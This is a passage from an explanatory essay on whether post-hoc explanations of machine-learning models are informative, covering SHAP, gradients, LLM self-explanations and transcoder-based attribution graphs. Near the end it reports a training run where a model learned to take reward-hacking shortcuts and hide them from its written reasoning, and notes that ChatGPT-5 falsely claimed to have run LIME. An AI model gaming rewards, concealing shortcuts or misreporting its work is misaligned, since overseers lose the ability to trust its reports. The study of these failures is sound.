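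The recourse result partly depends on how Bilodeau and colleagues read the scores. Their rule predicts that raising a feature will raise the output if the feature's score is above some threshold. For the linear model 2x with a baseline of 0, the score at x = −1 is −2, so with a threshold of 0 the rule wrongly predicts that raising x won't raise the output. If values are spread symmetrically around the baseline, the rule does no better than chance on linear models. A user who divided the score by x minus the baseline would get the exact slope.

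This may be why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, because no value can then be lower. The experiment is good evidence against using the sign of a SHAP score to decide which way to change a feature, but weaker evidence that the scores contain nothing useful about trained networks. The image tests also put SHAP at a disadvantage, because they changed one pixel at a time while the SHAP software masked groups of pixels.

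### The price of asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on nearby inputs. To find out whether an output reacts to a feature, they try n random values within the range and look for a change. This never raises a false alarm, and they give the chance of detecting a real effect as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the width of the range and L is the steepest slope the model can have. For several features together, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is raised to the power of the number of features, so the cost grows exponentially. They prove that no other way of choosing the inputs avoids this growth in the worst case.

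Their example is a watermark of ten pixels, a range of 5%, a change in output of 1% and a maximum slope of 1. They estimate that roughly 20,000 runs detect an effect over 90% of the time.

The formula is too optimistic for the worst case because it assumes that the peak of the effect lies well inside the range. If the output changes only when all ten pixels are near their upper limits, the chance of hitting the effect in one run drops from 0.4¹⁰ to 0.2¹⁰, and the same procedure needs about 22 million runs. Even then, 11 runs are enough to check a single feature, as an individual curve does, but ruling out every joint effect of many features takes far more.

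### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's behaviour beyond the prediction itself. Their article dates from 2025, and a revision of 30 November 2026 has a new definition that compares three sets of functions:

- F contains every function that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees.
- F_predict contains the functions in F that give the observed output for the case.
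- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the given explanation is also correct.

The explanation is **informative** if, for large enough random samples of other inputs, there is some chance that a function in F_predict produces a set of outputs that no function in F_explain can produce. It is uninformative if, on practically every sample, functions in F_explain can still produce every set of outputs that functions in F_predict can.

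This requirement is weak, but some explanations fail it even though they rule out some functions. A decision tree's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is almost always 0. A gradient of 0 rules out trees that split exactly at the case. But moving such a split very slightly gives a tree with the same outputs on the sample, so the gradient is an uninformative explanation.

For a more typical example, suppose a user knows only that a model is differentiable, returns 0 at x = 0 and has a gradient of 1 there. Two functions that fit are

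f(x) = x and g(x) = −x + 0.02 sin(100x).

The ripple in g never changes the output by more than 0.02, but at x = 0 it changes the slope from −1 to 1. At x = 0.5, f returns 0.5 and g returns about −0.5. The gradient is correct for both functions, but it doesn't show whether the output rises or falls over any useful distance.

A limit on curvature, meaning how fast the slope can change, helps. If the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of x, the output at 0.5 must be between 0.25 and 0.75, which rules out g. A limit on the slope itself does not help, because the slope of g stays between −3 and 1 even when a large k makes the ripple (2/k) sin(kx) as small as one likes.

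Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on slope | Slope and curvature both have known limits |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the slope does and the user also sees the model's score at the counterfactual |
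| SHAP with marginal averaging | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |

The proof for SHAP works because the scores depend only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case being explained. If features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep tree can therefore give each sampled input its own tiny leaf with any output, then adjust the output elsewhere to restore the average, without changing the SHAP scores. A tree of limited depth eventually runs out of leaves and can't make this adjustment.

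Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations from the methods in the table is still uninformative over the same classes, but for anchors they prove this only if the rules do not overlap.

Two exceptions are an anchor with 100% precision and a counterfactual known to be the nearest. Both are informative even for trees of any depth, because each describes a whole region. For example, if the nearest rejected input is 0.48 away, the model approves everything closer than that. These exceptions don't fit the paper's informal conjecture that only simple functions can have useful local explanations for every case. In practice, software usually searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, and testing an anchor on a sample can't prove that its precision is 100%.

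### Do real models behave this badly?

The theorems concern local explanations, so they do not cover permutation importance, partial dependence plots or global surrogates. Günther and colleagues also restrict their results to tabular data and leave text and language models to future work.

Even for tabular data, the SHAP result depends on continuous features. Many applicants share the same number of missed payments or the same age in years, so the step in the proof about shared values fails. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant within the cells of a fixed grid. A model whose features take only finitely many values is such a function if every combination of values can occur. But if two features are always equal, SHAP can become uninformative again, because marginal averaging uses points outside the data.

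A deeper objection is that the standard is very strict. If a model could be any differentiable function, its outputs for a million applicants would logically imply nothing about its output for the next applicant. People still learn from such data because they accept conclusions that are probably true. Günther and colleagues say they would like to extend their framework to such conclusions.

Training may also produce models much simpler than the class allows. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest this is why gradients worked on some of their tabular datasets. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a function like g, with a ripple at exactly the case being explained. But the evidence on trained models is mixed, since Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that some explanations of neural networks were very unstable. A user who sees one explanation can't tell whether it came from a simple model or one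 like g.

The positive results are also weaker than they seem. A tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 leaves, and the proof establishes a restriction only for samples large enough to use up all of them. "Informative" therefore means only that an explanation rules something out, and Günther and colleagues stress that an informative explanation may still be useless.

### Adding a guarantee, or doing without one

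As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose reporting a fact about the model's simplicity or stability together with the explanation. For a gradient, this could be a radius r and a number δ such that the gradients at any two points within that radius differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. They prove that this makes the gradient informative even if the user knows only that the model's slope is bounded.

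In the toy model, δ is 1 everywhere. At (2, 1), the gradient predicts that raising both features by 0.3 will give an output of 2.9. The guarantee limits the error to half δ times the squared distance, or 0.09, so the output must be between 2.81 and 2.99. The actual output is 2.3 × 1.3 = 2.99.

For a real model, someone has to establish r and δ first. The limit must hold at every nearby point, so checking a sample is not enough. A company could instead choose a model with a built-in limit, such as a shallow tree, but this again raises the question of whether it needs a black box.

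Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the article, is due to discuss the consequences for the EU's AI Act at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, on 9 December 2026. In her abstract, she questions the use of post-hoc explanations for complex models in legal settings and suggests adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to the explanations.

Günther and colleagues accept that explanations used to explore data or debug code need no such guarantee, because an occasional wrong lead does little harm. When LIME highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, a developer could delete the word and run the classifier again. A rejected applicant who receives only a list of scores usually can't run a similar test.

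## Using the four families on language models, from 2023

Researchers designed most post-hoc methods for models that turn an image or a table row into a single prediction. A language model predicts a text's next token, which is a word or part of a word, then adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The four families still apply, but the features and the output are harder to define.

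### Words as features

A method typically finds out which words mattered by removing some of them and running the model again. Suppose a model gives the review "The film was not good" a 10% chance of being positive. If the chance rises to 90% without "not", that word matters. But removing "good" leaves "The film was not", an off-data point because hardly anyone would post such a review. Filling the gap with a plausible word makes a proper sentence, but the score for "good" then depends on whether the replacement is "bad" or "long".

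Heatmaps suit text well because software can colour each word by its score. Effect plots mostly don't, because words, unlike incomes, have no scale from low to high.

The output causes more trouble. An answer can run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. One option is to explain the probability of the whole answer:

log p(answer) = sum over its tokens of log p(token, given the prompt and the answer so far).

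This number depends on the answer's exact wording. "Yes" and "That's right" can mean the same thing, yet removing a word from the prompt could make one more likely and the other less likely. The first tokens of an answer also act as features for the later ones. Once a model has written "No", the rest of the sentence may depend mostly on that word, so the explanation attributes little of the rest to the prompt. A researcher could instead measure how much the answer's meaning changes, but that usually requires a second model, which has its own errors.

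Computing time is another obstacle. Calculating exact Shapley values for a text split into 20 segments requires running the model on 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets of them, which would take 12 days at one second per run. Using longer segments reduces the number of runs, but a score for a whole paragraph doesn't show which word in it mattered.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also write an explanation along with its answer, with almost no extra computation. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) compared such self-explanations from ChatGPT with LIME and occlusion for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

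In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), Teofili, Firmani and colleagues tested three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as the same camera in two shops. The answer is yes or no, which avoids the problem of explaining a long text. The researchers used ten datasets, three of which they created.

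Each model had to score the features and propose a counterfactual, an edited pair of records that would reverse its answer. The features were either whole fields, such as a price, or single words. The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with ten worked examples. They compared the results with three post-hoc methods:

- LEMON removes or replaces features and fits a linear formula to the model's answers, much as LIME does.
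- CERTA copies values from other records into one of the pair and counts how often each change reverses the answer.
- MINUN searches for a short series of word edits that reverses the answer.

To test the scores, Teofili and colleagues removed the top 10% of features, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each stage they measured F1, which combines the share of true matches the model finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct. If the highest-scored features are the right ones, F1 falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. To test a counterfactual, they ran the model on it.

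| Test | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the F1 curve, fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Area under the F1 curve, words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that reversed the answer, fields | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The post-hoc methods did significantly better in every comparison, but the tests favour them. LEMON and CERTA find important features by altering the records and rerunning the model, which is also how the test works. CERTA's counterfactuals succeeded every time, as expected from a method that keeps running the model until the answer changes. F1 also drops to 0 once the model finds no true matches, so the test shows little about why the model rejected the other pairs.

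Other results also count against the self-explanations. For Claude and Llama, the feature rankings from two different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5. The researchers asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME and gave the formula for the weights, but LIME needs many runs of a model, and these scores came from one. Several of its replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude's replies described a method inspired by LIME but stated that it had not run the full algorithm, while Llama's account changed from case to case.

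With the plain prompt, Claude's explanations appeared worse when its answer was wrong, with an area 0.47 larger than when it was right. This result is harder to interpret because F1 may measure agreement with the true labels. If it does, F1 starts at 0 for a set of wrong answers, and removing the feature that caused a mistake would raise it, making a good explanation look bad.

The post-hoc methods also had consistency problems. CERTA can score whole fields or the words in them, and averaging the word scores in each field should rank the fields in roughly the same order as scoring them directly. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.35 for Claude, so the choice between words and fields can change the explanation.

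**A hybrid method**, called ELLMER, uses self-explanations to choose which features to test. It collects the top features from all three prompts, keeps the most frequent ones (starting with five when the features are words), and uses a post-hoc method to alter only those. Its results were nearly as good as those of the full post-hoc methods. The article's abstract gives the saving as up to a factor of ten, but its results section reports ten to a hundred times fewer tokens.

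This is a sensible use of self-explanations, since the post-hoc method checks the features they suggest, but it can't check features they leave out. ELLMER adds features only if the ones it has kept receive too little of the total score. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on something it doesn't mention, such as an applicant's race, should add that feature to the list by hand.

### Replacement models

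All of these methods treat the language model as a black box, while the modern form of simplification uses its internal parts. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with a more readable network and called the result a replacement model.

Each layer of a language model normally contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes the information at each token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced the MLPs in these steps:

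1. Train a new network, a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of the MLPs. It has millions of units. Each unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Penalise the transcoder for using many units at once. Training minimises (squared error in the MLP outputs) + λ × (penalty for active units), where a larger λ means fewer active units.
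3. Label the units by looking at the texts that activate them. One unit might respond to Michael Jordan, and another might make the model name a sport.
4. Run the language model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, and leave attention as it was.

Ameisen and colleagues call the units "features", although they are parts of the network and not inputs to it.

In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million units, of which about 88 were active per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which made them harder to match than tokens in ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for the replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so the two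 figures can't show which replacement is better.

Errors build up because each layer of the replacement model receives inputs that errors in earlier layers have already distorted. The transcoder was trained only on the original model's inputs, so it has to extrapolate, as a model does on inputs unlike its training data.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a **local replacement model**. They fix the attention pattern at its original values and add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token. The output matches the original model's exactly, but only because of this correction. For example, the toy model's surrogate 0.9x₁² returns 3.6 at (2, 1) instead of 2. Subtracting 1.6 makes it exact at that point, but if x₂ rises to 2, the model returns 4 while the corrected surrogate still returns 2.

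The local model yields an attribution graph, a diagram of how input tokens and units affect one another and the output. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing units in the original model. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. This fits the graph well, but suppressing the units for the 9 gave 91, not the expected 92.

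Such experiments are the best evidence for a graph because they test the original model, not the copy. Across many pairs of units, the influence in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier unit. But when the researchers made the same change in the local replacement and the original, the effects were similar one layer later and differed much more in the layers after that.

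### What the error terms hide

The added errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace a path back through them. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output led back to words in the prompt, and the remaining 39% started at error nodes.

The part of the computation that a graph leaves unexplained can be exactly the part someone wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software with the letters scrambled. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

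Fixing the attention pattern hides other steps. When the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because the network had internally marked option B as correct. The graph did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that step depended on the attention pattern.

Small errors would not prove that a transcoder uses the same mechanisms as the model, either. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data and still use different mechanisms, which might fail on unfamiliar text. Friedman and colleagues had found such failures in simplified versions of much smaller networks.

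### Do the units belong to the model?

According to Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders to see what their units correspond to in the original model.

Many units were near copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for about half of all unit activity. The other units often changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. Of about 32,000 units in the smallest transcoder, 9,800 had a close match in the second run. In a transcoder with a million units, only 22,000 did. Two researchers could therefore explain the same model with largely different sets of units, for the same reason that two runs of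 LIME can disagree. A more serious fault than this instability is that the units that weren't copies of neurons also failed to match the slopes of the original MLP.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tried a replacement without a transcoder. They kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained a small linear correction for those neurons' combined output. This replacement predicted the original model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves its training score without bringing it closer to the model's behaviour.

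Transcoders can still be useful. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder unit whose strongest response was to that phrase, but they found such a neuron for almost none of the phrases. Transcoders may be better for finding narrow concepts, and neurons may be better for following what the model does with them.

### Why written reasoning does not fill the gap

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to read than an attribution graph, and it can expose faults nobody was looking for. But it is part of the model's output, so training can change it without changing the model's other behavior.

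*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without doing the task properly) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

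In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon.

Written reasoning is still useful for catching faults. At the start of the run, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts. Developers can investigate any shortcut the model mentions, but they can't conclude much when it mentions none, especially after training that rewards leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning.

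### Old failures and new ones

Language models share three problems with the earlier models for tables and images. Explanation methods may use inputs unlike the training data, scores depend on the replacement values, and a surrogate may match the model's output through a different mechanism. The remedy is also the same: test the original model.

The lack of a single output to explain and the size of the supposedly readable copy are both mostly new problems. TREPAN's trees stopped at 15 questions, whereas an attribution graph for one short prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after software has removed the least important ones. Someone has to group and label the nodes by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some units even for simple addition.

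Training that distorts explanations is only partly new, because developers could already build a biased model that looked harmless in LIME's explanations. They had to set out to deceive, whereas Google's penalty had a similar effect by mistake.
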